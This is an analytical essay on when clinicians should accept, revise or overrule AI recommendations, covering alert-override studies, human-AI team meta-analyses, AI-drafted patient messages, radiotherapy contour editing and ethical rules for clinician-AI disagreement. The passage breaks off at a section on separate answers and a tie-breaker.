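Hospitals have decades of records of doctors dismissing automated warnings about prescriptions. In *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017) examined three years of these records, from 2009 to 2012, at a 793-bed US teaching hospital. The alerts came from fixed rules and were issued well before the current generation of AI. Doctors overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Across all the alert types in the study, about 60% of overrides were appropriate, but this share varied enormously by type.

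| Type of alert | What a doctor does by overriding it | Share of overrides that were appropriate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate drug | Prescribes a drug that seems to repeat one the patient already takes | 98% |
| Allergy | Prescribes a drug despite a recorded allergy | 96.5% |
| Formulary | Keeps a drug when the hospital's list suggests a substitute | 82.5% |
| Drug interaction | Prescribes two drugs that may react with each other | 62% |
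| Age | Keeps a drug that may be unsuitable at the patient's age | 26.4% |
| Kidney function | Keeps a drug that may be unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 2.2% |

The figure for interactions comes from *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a review of 23 such studies. To judge whether an override was appropriate, pharmacists, doctors or nurses checked the prescriber's reason against guidelines and the patient's chart. One common reason was that the patient had tolerated the drug before. That can be a true broken leg, because it is a verifiable fact that directly undermines the warning. Another was "will monitor", meaning that the prescriber accepted the warning might be right and promised to watch for the harm.

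If "appropriate" roughly means right, the doctors in Nanji's study did better than if they had obeyed every alert, because their right overrides outnumbered their wrong ones by about three to two. They did better because many of the alerts were poor. For alerts about kidney function, obeying every one would have been far better. The same hospital's doctors therefore look like excellent or terrible reviewers depending on the type of alert, and the hospital could not tell which from the override rate alone.

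The usual explanation for the bad overrides is alert fatigue, in which people who have dismissed many useless warnings start dismissing the useful ones too. Nanji and colleagues suggest refining the alerts that doctors nearly always have good reason to override. In the review by Poly and colleagues, all five studies that looked for harm from drugs found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

### Staff who resisted faulty scores

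Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were more likely to override a recommendation when the risk score they saw was wrong. They use the computed score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the displayed scores with the ones staff should have seen. The difference in overrides held even when staff needed a supervisor's approval.

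The hotline staff had a better chance of spotting errors than the bail judges did. They had heard the report themselves and could look up the family's history, so a score that failed to reflect that history would have seemed odd. The study measured whether staff resisted miscalculated scores, not whether their decisions protected more children. Still, it is good evidence that people can notice a malfunction during real work without being told to look for one.

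### Better than the person, or better than both?

A hospital can test whether a doctor does better with an AI than without it, which matters when deciding whether to buy the tool. It can also test whether the doctor and the AI together do better than whichever is more accurate alone. If the AI is more accurate, this second test shows whether the doctor's review adds anything to accuracy. The experienced clinicians who went from 58% to 75% with the help of a rule that scored 83% did better than they had without the rule, but worse than the rule alone.

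*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were in tasks where people made decisions. The combination did significantly better in creative tasks, such as writing a text, than in decision tasks. That difference is relevant to doctors who edit drafts, but only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

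People and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was more accurate. The seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues compiled show the same pattern.

At least 20 of the 106 experiments were in medicine, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The article also describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists did no better on average with the AI's help than when reading alone.

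Vaccaro's experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so the AI in them is old. Better AI probably makes the second test harder to pass, because a reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more chances to overrule a right answer. But experiments that give the person and the AI the same image can't show what a reviewer gains from examining the patient or phoning the family. The evidence against reviewers is therefore strongest for tasks in which the AI receives all the relevant information.

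### The argument for leaving doctors out

In August 2026, the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best in Medical Care?*, an opinion piece by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI already equals or outperforms doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing chronic disease. They expect AI that works alone to be ready for some medical workflows by 2030. They also claim that once an AI is consistently better than doctors, having a doctor correct its errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

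Medical Economics describes several studies in which AI did better than physicians or standard care. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians who worked on 302 of those cases did so in 15.9%. In 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, at a lower cost, but the physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

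The doctors in all of these comparisons worked without the AI, so the results support the claim that AI can beat doctors but don't show what happens when a doctor reviews its answers. On that question, the JAMA article cites the reviews of human-AI teams and offers two explanations. The first is algorithm aversion, which, according to the article, appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts. The second is that doctors who rely on AI lose their skills. The article also cites chess, where the best teams of people and computers beat computers alone for some years, but no longer did by 2017. Chess differs from medicine, though, because the computer sees the whole board, while a doctor's advantage over an AI often depends on knowing something the AI doesn't.

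Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite more direct evidence in a September reply, which the physician Robert Wachter published on his own site in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). In a study of 461 patient visits, an AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to those recommendations then saw the patient. The physicians' own recommendations were worse than the AI's. This study is closer to actual review than anything else they cite, but some physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations. For those physicians, the result shows only that the AI did better than an unaided doctor.

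Two of the four authors would gain from the future they predict. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI company in primary care, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Emanuel is a venture partner at a firm that invests in healthcare, according to *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a scathing column in The Medical Republic. These interests are a good reason to check which studies the authors chose, but they don't affect the Vaccaro meta-analysis, which other people carried out.

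The paper acknowledges several limits. Most of its evidence comes from simulated examinations. A few studies since 2024 found that doctors did as well as AI or better, for example in diagnosing an intermittent form of atrial fibrillation and in cases with unusual features. Language models can still behave unpredictably when testers deliberately try to make them fail. No current robot can deliver a baby or perform a colonoscopy on its own.

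### The replies

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji notes that hospitals' quality improvement efforts have often improved measures such as the share of patients who received a recommended test, without making patients healthier. Most studies that favour AI use measures of this kind. In a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, a language model improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed.

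Emanuel's side could answer that the Kenyan clinicians still made the decisions and may have ignored good advice, so the trial doesn't show that an AI working alone would also have failed. But it shows that better paperwork and plans can leave patients no better off, and Ranji is right that only real-world trials measuring patients' health can settle whether AI alone gives better care. The same standard applies to human reviewers, and few of the studies in their favour measured patients' health.

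Wachter agrees that doctors may sometimes get in the way when an AI has a well-organised set of facts. He and his critics, Emanuel and Baker-Butler, disagree about how the AI gets those facts. Wachter cited an Oxford study in which lay people who consulted an AI reached worse diagnoses than the AI did from written cases, because patients often don't know which details matter. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that those lay people were passing on someone else's scripted symptoms, so "the worst headache of my life" could reach the AI as a bad headache. They cite a Google system called AMIE that interviewed actors playing patients. Expert physicians rated it favourably for drawing out the patient's complaints in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for doctors.

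If an AI can take a full history by itself, it will have many of the broken-leg facts that only the doctor now knows, and doctors will have fewer good reasons to override it. They would still know what they had seen or felt in a physical examination, and what a frightened patient would tell only a person. Studies that use actors with a script can't measure how useful that information is.

Another objection is that most experiments test an AI that is working as intended, so their averages leave out the benefit of having a reviewer when it isn't. An AI can repeat one mistake with every patient who takes a certain combination of drugs, in every clinic that uses it. Doctors' errors are more scattered, so a second doctor will often catch what the first one missed. The fault at the child-welfare hotline was a repeated error, and staff partly made up for it.

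The benefit of human review depends on how often the AI malfunctions. Suppose an AI is normally right in 85% of cases and reviewers lower that to 83%. When it malfunctions, it is right in only 40% of cases, and reviewers raise that to 75%. Review then improves overall accuracy only if the malfunction affects more than about 5% of cases. For rarer faults, automatic checks that detect a malfunction and call in a doctor could do better than constant review, unless the faults cause unusually serious harm.

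The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases, but they defend the doctor's role on other grounds. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) quotes their October commentary in Annals of Internal Medicine. Choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, and they argue that this choice has no single correct answer. Patients often differ from the people in the trials behind a guideline, or want something other than what the trials measured. Someone has to answer for departing from the guideline, and Parsons and Rodman say an AI can't because it has nothing to lose.

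If Parsons and Rodman are right, studies that score treatment plans against guidelines will count some good overrides as errors. A 90-year-old patient who prefers to stay at home may be well served by a doctor who rejects a correct recommendation for surgery. The argument doesn't extend to questions that have an answer, such as whether a nodule is malignant. It also doesn't justify signing whatever the AI proposes, because Parsons and Rodman say accountability is real only if the doctor still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the result.

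The American Medical Association (AMA) insists that physicians must stay in the loop. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the AMA said in its August framework that individual tasks will change, while physicians' lasting responsibilities, including clinical judgement and human connection, will stay much the same. Its chief executive, John Whyte, conceded that Emanuel may be right about the tasks, but said that "medicine is not a collection of tasks". The AMA also wants AI tools to give physicians information they can understand and evaluate, which reviewers need to find errors.

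The AMA represents physicians, so it has an interest in the outcome too. Its position also doesn't settle whether a doctor's review improves the AI's answer on a particular task. Even if medicine is more than a collection of tasks, the review can still make that answer worse. A hospital could let an AI read routine scans by itself and have doctors spend the time saved talking to patients about what to do next.

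### Why clinicians can't be the failsafe

In The BMJ, Toro-Tobon and colleagues share the JAMA authors' doubts about reviewers, but they fear that everyone will count on doctors to stop bad recommendations, whereas the JAMA authors fear that doctors will spoil good ones. They argue that the "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for an AI's safety from its developers to doctors, who already work at the limits of their time and attention. Those doctors would have to treat their patients while also detecting the errors of systems whose workings they can't see.

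When a hospital relies on a doctor's review instead of testing, the risk is greatest with tools nobody else has checked, because they depend most on the reviewer. Toro-Tobon notes that hospitals often build their own risk scores for emergency departments, without the regulation that applies to diagnostic AI in radiology. Many of the language models used in primary care are unregulated general-purpose products.

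The experiments on bad advice support this concern. The physicians in the simulated intensive care unit would have let 17% of dangerous doses through. Such a check is well worth having as one of several, but a hospital should not rely on it alone. Even stopping every dangerous recommendation would not resolve the concern raised in JAMA, because a reviewer could still reject too many good ones.

### Loss of skill

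Working with AI may also make reviewers worse at their job. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compares colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres in Poland began using AI to find polyps in late 2021. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

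The JAMA paper cites this pattern as a reason to expect reviewers to get worse. The drop is large, and a missed adenoma can become a cancer. But this was not a randomised comparison, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill. They may instead have searched less attentively once they were used to the AI pointing things out, which might be easier to reverse but would harm patients just as much while it lasted.

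If reviewers lose skill over time, the pessimistic prediction about them will become more accurate. If a reviewer's accuracy falls from 75% to 70% while the AI's stays at 85%, and their errors are independent, the odds that the AI is right when they disagree rise from about 1.9:1 to 2.4:1, so fewer of the reviewer's objections justify an override. The reviewer would also be less able to take over when the AI breaks down.

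## When should a recommendation be revised?

The evidence that reviewers worsen an accurate AI's results comes mostly from tasks in which they choose between its answer and their own. Revising a drafted letter or an outline of an organ is a different task, because the doctor can keep part of it and change the rest. When there are only two answers, rejecting one leaves the other, but a doctor who deletes a bad sentence from a letter may still have to write a better one. The doctor has to find and fix errors and omissions without keeping a mistaken idea that the rest of the draft depends on.

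### Errors that physicians left in drafts

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians correct errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians each reviewed 18 patient messages with drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20, and only one physician corrected all four.

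Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors. One draft misspelt a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the message but left the error in. So an edit doesn't prove that the reviewer found the error. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe to use. No group answered the same messages without a draft, so we don't know how many physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis on their own.

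A physician could have checked the drug name against a medication list and the vaccination advice against current guidance. The ketoacidosis was harder to see, because advice about stomach viruses can be accurate for a child who has one. To catch it, a physician had to ask what else could explain the child's symptoms. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged it, but most missed the other errors too, so this small experiment doesn't show that omissions are much harder to catch than false statements.

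Omissions are probably harder for reviewers to catch than visible errors. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, points out that to catch an omission, a reviewer has to recognise what is missing instead of correcting what is there. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, found weak evidence of this at Stanford. They used an AI checker to look for errors in 1,570 drafted replies. It found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded, so clinicians avoided many of the bad drafts. Obvious faults, such as another patient's data, were less common in the drafts they used, but failures to escalate care or to say when to seek help were slightly more common.

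Those increases were about one percentage point or less and could have come from one or two messages. In a test, the checker's error labels matched a physician's for only half of the messages. The checker also examined the drafts before clinicians edited them, so clinicians may have added some of the missing advice.

Omissions are also more common than inventions, at least in AI summaries. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 evaluation of 100 clinical summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which found omissions in 25 and invented statements in two. AI replies to patients often leave out questions. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while language models with minimal instructions did so in only 2%.

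Checking every sentence against the patient's record will reveal false statements but not these omissions. Clinicians surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported verifying only about 70% of AI-drafted content on average, and those who trusted the AI more tended to verify less. To find omissions, a reviewer also needs to know roughly what the text should contain. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that AI-written notes most often left out the patient's social circumstances, normal findings and symptoms the patient had reported, so a doctor could look for those first.

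### How much do clinicians keep, and does it save time?

Clinicians ignore most AI-drafted replies in live use. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes hospital deployments of GPT-4 in which clinicians used between 12% and 36% of the drafts. In one deployment, they used only 2.6% with little or no editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts. They answered messages about 7% faster, but the system also produced drafts for the 80% of messages that received no reply, which gave staff more to read.

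Participants in Biro's simulation had to review and edit every draft, whereas clinicians in these hospitals could write their own reply, so the simulation may exaggerate how often doctors send a faulty draft unedited. The deployments date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may write drafts that are worth using more often.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) timed 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital who sent 919 replies in 2024. The clinicians saw a GPT-4 draft and chose whether to start from it or from a blank page. The times are medians, so the columns don't add up exactly.

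| How the clinician replied | Share of replies | Reading | Writing | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Started from the draft and kept at least a tenth of it | 25% | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |
| Started from the draft and kept less than a tenth | 33% | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |
| Started from a blank page | 42% | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |

Clinicians wrote fastest when they kept a substantial part of the draft, but they spent longer reading first, so their total time was not significantly different from when they started with a blank page. They took the longest to write when they started from the draft but discarded most of it. Those messages may have been harder to answer, since messages were not randomly assigned. Still, the times suggest that a clinician who sees that a draft is unsuitable should abandon it before starting to edit.

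Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the study by Seegmiller and colleagues, says in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* that a doctor who has to edit 75% of an AI-drafted message may spend more time and energy than writing it from scratch would take. He guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit only when doctors edit less than 30% of the text. Both figures are estimates, because the study didn't measure editing time.

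The study drew on 146,000 exchanges in which clinicians at a rural US health system had answered patients themselves. Seegmiller and colleagues used most of them to train AI models. They then had these and other models draft replies to separate test messages, and counted what a clinician would have to delete and add to turn each draft into the clinician's own reply.

The best commercial model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced drafts that covered on average 43% of the content in the clinician's reply. Only 20% of the draft's content matched that reply, so the clinician would have had to delete the other 80%. Seegmiller and colleagues combine the two percentages into one score and estimate that the drafts would reduce editing by 26%.

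By Burdick's estimate, such drafts would hardly be worth editing. But when the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the reduction was only 24%. Many of the counted edits must therefore reflect differences in judgement or style between competent clinicians rather than mistakes. A doctor deciding whether a draft needs too much work should count only the changes that matter to the patient. Rewriting a correct explanation in one's own words takes time and may introduce a new error.

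### Edits that don't go far enough

A reviewer who edits a draft may also stay too close to it, a form of anchoring. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) observed this in *The effect of using a large language model*. In 2023, six radiation oncologists first answered invented messages from cancer patients by themselves, then edited replies drafted by GPT-4. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The edited drafts were also much closer in content to GPT-4's drafts than to the oncologists' own replies.

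Some of this was an improvement, because the drafts gave more explanation and told patients more often what to do if their condition changed. The oncologists were told to make the drafts acceptable, so they had no reason to delete useful text. But the drafts were less likely to tell a patient to come in for an examination. In 7.1% of their assessments, the oncologists thought the unedited draft could cause severe harm, usually because it misjudged how urgent the problem was. Correcting that error may require changing the whole message, because a long, reassuring explanation can make an added instruction to go to hospital seem optional.

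Radiotherapy allows a more exact measurement, because researchers can measure in millimetres how far a reviewer moves an outline. Before treatment, software outlines the area to be irradiated and the organs to be spared, and a clinician corrects the outlines. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, asked 13 physicians to correct outlines for bladder cancer treatment that algorithms had transferred from an earlier scan. The researchers examined places where two algorithms disagreed by more than 5 mm. In 151 of 169 comparisons, the outline that started out worse was still worse after correction. On average,

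$$\text{remaining error} \approx 0.70 \times \text{starting error}$$

so a physician who started with an outline 10 mm off would finish about 7 mm off. The physician who corrected the most still left 43% of the error, while another removed essentially none. Those with more than two years of experience in outlining left somewhat less than beginners did.

The corrections were still useful. With a 3 mm safety margin, they reduced the share of test areas that would have received too little radiation from 38% to 23%. But the researchers had deliberately chosen places where the software performed badly, and nobody drew the outlines from scratch, so the experiment can't show whether starting over would have been better.

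Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, made that comparison. Two experienced oncologists outlined the prostate by hand and, two months later, edited an AI's outlines of the same patients. The researchers scored each outline by its overlap with one that a panel of experts had agreed on:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared volume}}{\text{volume of outline 1} + \text{volume of outline 2}}$$

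The AI's outlines scored 0.74 for accuracy. Editing raised this to 0.81 for one oncologist and 0.80 for the other, but both scored higher when they drew the outlines by hand (0.85 and 0.83). The two oncologists agreed with each other more when they edited the AI's outlines (0.89) than when they drew their own (0.78), so a hospital that measured only agreement would have wrongly concluded that the AI made them more accurate.

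For the bladder and the upper ends of the thigh bones, edited outlines were about as accurate as hand-drawn ones or better. These structures have clear boundaries, so an oncologist can see where an outline is wrong. The edge of the prostate is harder to see, so outlining it takes more judgement.

Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that the oncologists may have knowingly accepted outlines that were good enough. When the researchers made a new treatment plan for each outline, the differences in radiation dose mostly disappeared. This is only partly reassuring, because a plan that fits its outline perfectly can still miss part of the prostate if the outline is wrong.

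Clinicians also edit less as they get used to a tool. Mason, Doherty and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation*, followed 1,255 radiotherapy patients in London over 18 months. The share of AI organ outlines that staff left unedited rose from 21.5% to 40%. Changes to the software and local practice caused part of the rise, but the share still rose when the researchers excluded the affected organs. Staff said they had stopped making changes that would not affect treatment. The researchers think automation bias probably contributed as well.

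Staff did notice large failures. In one two-month period, the software outlined only the lower part of the oesophagus in five of 11 patients, and staff completed the outlines. The audit also found that staff had edited a few outlines incorrectly. None of the unusual cases the researchers investigated affected treatment.

### Revise or start anew?

As a working rule, these results support revising a recommendation when the error is local and the reviewer can say exactly what it is and check the correction against a source such as the patient's record or a scan. They support rejecting it and starting again when its central judgement is wrong or when fixing it would mean changing most of the text.

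*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports a local error in which an AI summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, as "severe" when it was "moderate". A doctor can check the heart scan report and correct the word, but should also check whether anything else depended on it, because changing the word would not be enough if the summary went on to recommend surgery.

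An omission is local if the reviewer can supply what is missing without changing anything else. For example, a doctor can add the clinic's emergency number to a sound reply about a sprained ankle. The missed ketoacidosis was not a local omission, because all the advice about stomach viruses depended on the wrong diagnosis.

Under this rule, a physician would generally move an outline where the boundary is visible on the scan and redraw any stretch that is far off. If physicians leave 70% of an error in place, a 3 mm error shrinks to about 2 mm, which may not matter, but a 15 mm error would still be more than 10 mm. In the prostate study, the hand-drawn outlines were more accurate, though two oncologists are too few to show that redrawing would always be better.

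A reviewer who decides that the AI's central judgement is wrong is overriding the AI, and needs as much evidence as they would to reject a diagnosis. For example, disliking the tone of a letter is not evidence that its medical advice is wrong.

Dartmouth describes a message from a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might require her to adjust her diet.

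Suppose first that the draft had the wrong name for the reflux drug but rightly included a question about what else might be causing the nausea. The doctor could revise the draft in a few seconds by finding the correct name in the patient's medication list and changing it, and then send the reply.

The actual draft attributed the nausea to the medication and didn't include a question about whether the patient might be pregnant, though every statement in it may have been true. The medication list can't show whether she is pregnant, and the doctor needs her answer before giving advice. If the doctor only added the question at the end, the explanation about the drug would remain, and she might change her diet and ignore the question. The doctor should start over because the main judgement is premature, even though the draft is short and easy to edit.

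The physician in Dartmouth's example did this, replacing the advice with a question about whether she could be pregnant. A full reply could also ask when the nausea began and whether she can keep fluids down, and tell her when to seek urgent care. If her answers and a pregnancy test suggest that the drug is the cause, the doctor can still send the dietary advice.

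## What should happen when the reviewer and the AI disagree?

A doctor who rejects a letter drafted by AI can write a better one. Rejecting a diagnosis or treatment recommended by AI is riskier, because the doctor may be wrong. The doctor can use a default when nothing else about the case helps settle the disagreement, but there is often time to look for more evidence first.

Ethicists and regulators have proposed three rules for when a doctor and an AI disagree: follow the AI, let the doctor overrule it, or ask a second doctor. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) tests all three on an invented case written with help from clinical experts.

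### A small clot and a high risk of bleeding

A 75-year-old comes to the emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A CT scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a clot in one of the lung's smaller arteries. Untreated acute pulmonary embolism kills up to 30% of patients, and the standard treatment is an anticoagulant, a drug that stops clots from growing. But this patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut, so the drug could cause a serious bleed. Clots this small may not always need treatment, and the guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

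An imaginary AI called PE-TER, which has been in routine use for over five years and performs about as well as clinicians, recommends a full dose of anticoagulant. Dr Parker, who is experienced, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient is stable, and is worried about anticoagulants after a bad experience with them.

### Follow the AI

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch start from how doctors treat human experts. A general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should adopt the view of a specialist who knows more and makes fewer mistakes. If an AI outperforms the specialist in these ways, the specialist should likewise adopt the AI's view.

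They say this duty holds only "everything being equal". For example, a doctor might have practical know-how that no AI can encode, or a patient might have a right to refuse AI-assisted care. They also argue that following an AI whose workings nobody understands conflicts with patient-centred medicine, because the doctor can't tell the patient the reasons for the decision. They leave that conflict unresolved.

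Grote and Berens made a more modest argument in 2020 about a dermatologist and an AI that classify a skin lesion differently, with about equal confidence. As Pozzi and colleagues quote them, deferring to the AI "would seem like a reasonable choice", since its developers probably trained and validated it on the opinions of several experts, which would mean the dermatologist is disagreeing with more than one colleague.

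Under this rule, Dr Parker gives the full dose. But Bjerring and Busch's argument doesn't support that, because it assumes an AI that is more accurate than doctors and has more information. PE-TER is only about as good as a doctor, and it may have no information about the patient's worries. Grote and Berens' argument fits PE-TER better, but they were discussing a diagnosis. There is a right answer to whether a scan shows a clot, while the choice between a full dose and monitoring depends partly on how much the patient minds each risk.

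Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that, under English law, a doctor is not negligent merely for declining to follow a better-performing AI.

### Let the doctor overrule it

The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The World Health Organization and the American Medical Association want clinicians to have similar powers. In *German medical students' views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* (2022), a survey of 833 students, 82.5% agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail over a well-tested and accurate algorithm when the two differ on treatment, while 8.4% agreed that the algorithm should prevail.

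These rules give doctors the power to overrule an AI but little guidance on when to use it. One international guideline that Pozzi and colleagues quote offers only the words "when necessary". Pozzi and colleagues worry that doctors will overrule reliable systems out of algorithm aversion, and give an example from outside medicine. In 2015, a rollercoaster crash at the Alton Towers theme park in England seriously injured five people after a human overruled a computerised safety system.

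Under this rule, Dr Parker monitors the patient and gives no drug. Pozzi and colleagues object that simply overruling PE-TER wastes what it could contribute. Its recommendation might prompt Dr Parker to reconsider and choose a short course of anticoagulant, which is less likely to cause bleeding than the full dose.

That objection seems too strong, because a doctor who is allowed to override the AI can also choose the short course, which amounts to revising the recommendation. But Dr Parker should choose it only if it suits this patient, not because it lies halfway between the two proposals. A short course exposes the patient to a risk of bleeding for no benefit if the clot is harmless, and may be too little if the clot is dangerous.

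### Ask a second doctor

*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) proposes a "rule of disagreement". The doctor makes a diagnosis first, goes ahead if the AI agrees, and must ask another doctor if the AI contradicts it.

Some argue that an AI can't replace a colleague in an argument. Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or both see that they need more evidence. A doctor can't talk an AI out of a mistake or hold it responsible for one. But the doctor shouldn't ignore the AI, since its purpose is to catch the doctor's errors.

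Kempt and Nagel compare the AI to a colleague who gives a doctor a contrary diagnosis and dies before explaining it. They say the doctor could not just adopt that diagnosis, however good the colleague's record was, because the colleague can no longer answer for it. This is a good argument for having a living person take responsibility, but a weaker one for ignoring the track record, because a reliable colleague's last opinion would still be evidence that the doctor had made a mistake.

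The rule depends on the doctor answering first. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), a summary of their argument, Kempt and Nagel warn that staff may be tempted to look at the AI's answer first and work backwards to a matching diagnosis. They suggest software that responds only after the doctor has answered. They accept that their rule gives up some of the AI's speed and does little for places with few doctors. Where there is no doctor, they would let lay people use a suitable AI.

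For the patient with the clot, Pozzi and colleagues object that a second opinion could delay urgent treatment. The second doctor might also propose a third option, such as a drug that dissolves clots. The objection about delay would be stronger if the patient were getting worse, but this patient is stable and Dr Parker's own plan is to watch and wait, so there is probably time to phone a colleague. The objection about a third option is harder to answer, because a tie-breaker can settle a choice between two treatments but not necessarily among several.

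The rule also treats agreement as safe. Pozzi and colleagues, citing Jongsma and Sand's earlier reply to Kempt and Nagel, point out that a doctor and an AI can agree and both be wrong. In the earlier example of a reviewer and an AI that share many mistakes, one in eight of the answers they agreed on was wrong, and the rule of disagreement would send none of those cases to a second doctor.

### Facts, missing information and values

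Pozzi and colleagues conclude that none of the three rules suits every case, because the right response depends on the cause of the disagreement. They distinguish disputes about the evidence, about how much weight it deserves, and about values. The table applies these distinctions to patients with a suspected embolism and also separates disputed facts from missing information.

| Cause of the disagreement | Example | What could settle it |
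| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | The AI marks a clot on the scan and the doctor sees none | Another test, or a second reader |
| Missing information | The AI received the scan but not the history of bleeding | Adding the history and running the AI again |
| Weight of the evidence | Both have the history, but the AI's recommendation gives it less weight than the doctor does | Estimates of both risks for similar patients, and a specialist's advice |
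| Values | The patient fears another bleed more than the clot | A conversation with the patient |

Dr Parker and PE-TER agree that there is a clot, so a second reading of the scan would not resolve their disagreement. If PE-TER had only the scan, giving it the patient's history might resolve it. If it already had the history, both proposals could be cautious, since the full dose guards against the clot and monitoring avoids a bleed.

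Suppose, using invented figures, that the full dose would lower this patient's risk of dying from a clot from 2% to 1%, but raise the risk of a serious, non-fatal bleed from 2% to 6%. The full dose would prevent one death for every four extra bleeds, so it is worthwhile only for a patient who considers a bleed less than a quarter as bad as dying. Agreeing on the risks may therefore not be enough to settle the disagreement. A second doctor can check the risks, but has to ask the patient how bad a bleed would be compared with dying.

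When a disagreement is about facts, a hospital could also combine the two answers. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a method that adds up the probabilities the doctor and the AI give to each diagnosis and rescales the totals to 100%. If the doctor thinks pneumonia is 70% likely and heart failure 30%, and the AI gives 20% and 80%, the combined figures are 45% and 55%. This simple version gives the doctor and the AI equal weight even if one is much more accurate. The method also can't help a doctor decide whether to give a drug, because half a dose may be worse than a full dose or none.

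### Separate answers and a tie-breaker

The strongest evidence on disputed facts comes from Berger and colleagues, who compared two ways of using the same AI. In the usual one, a person sees the AI's recommendation and makes the final decision. In the other, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and the AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie.

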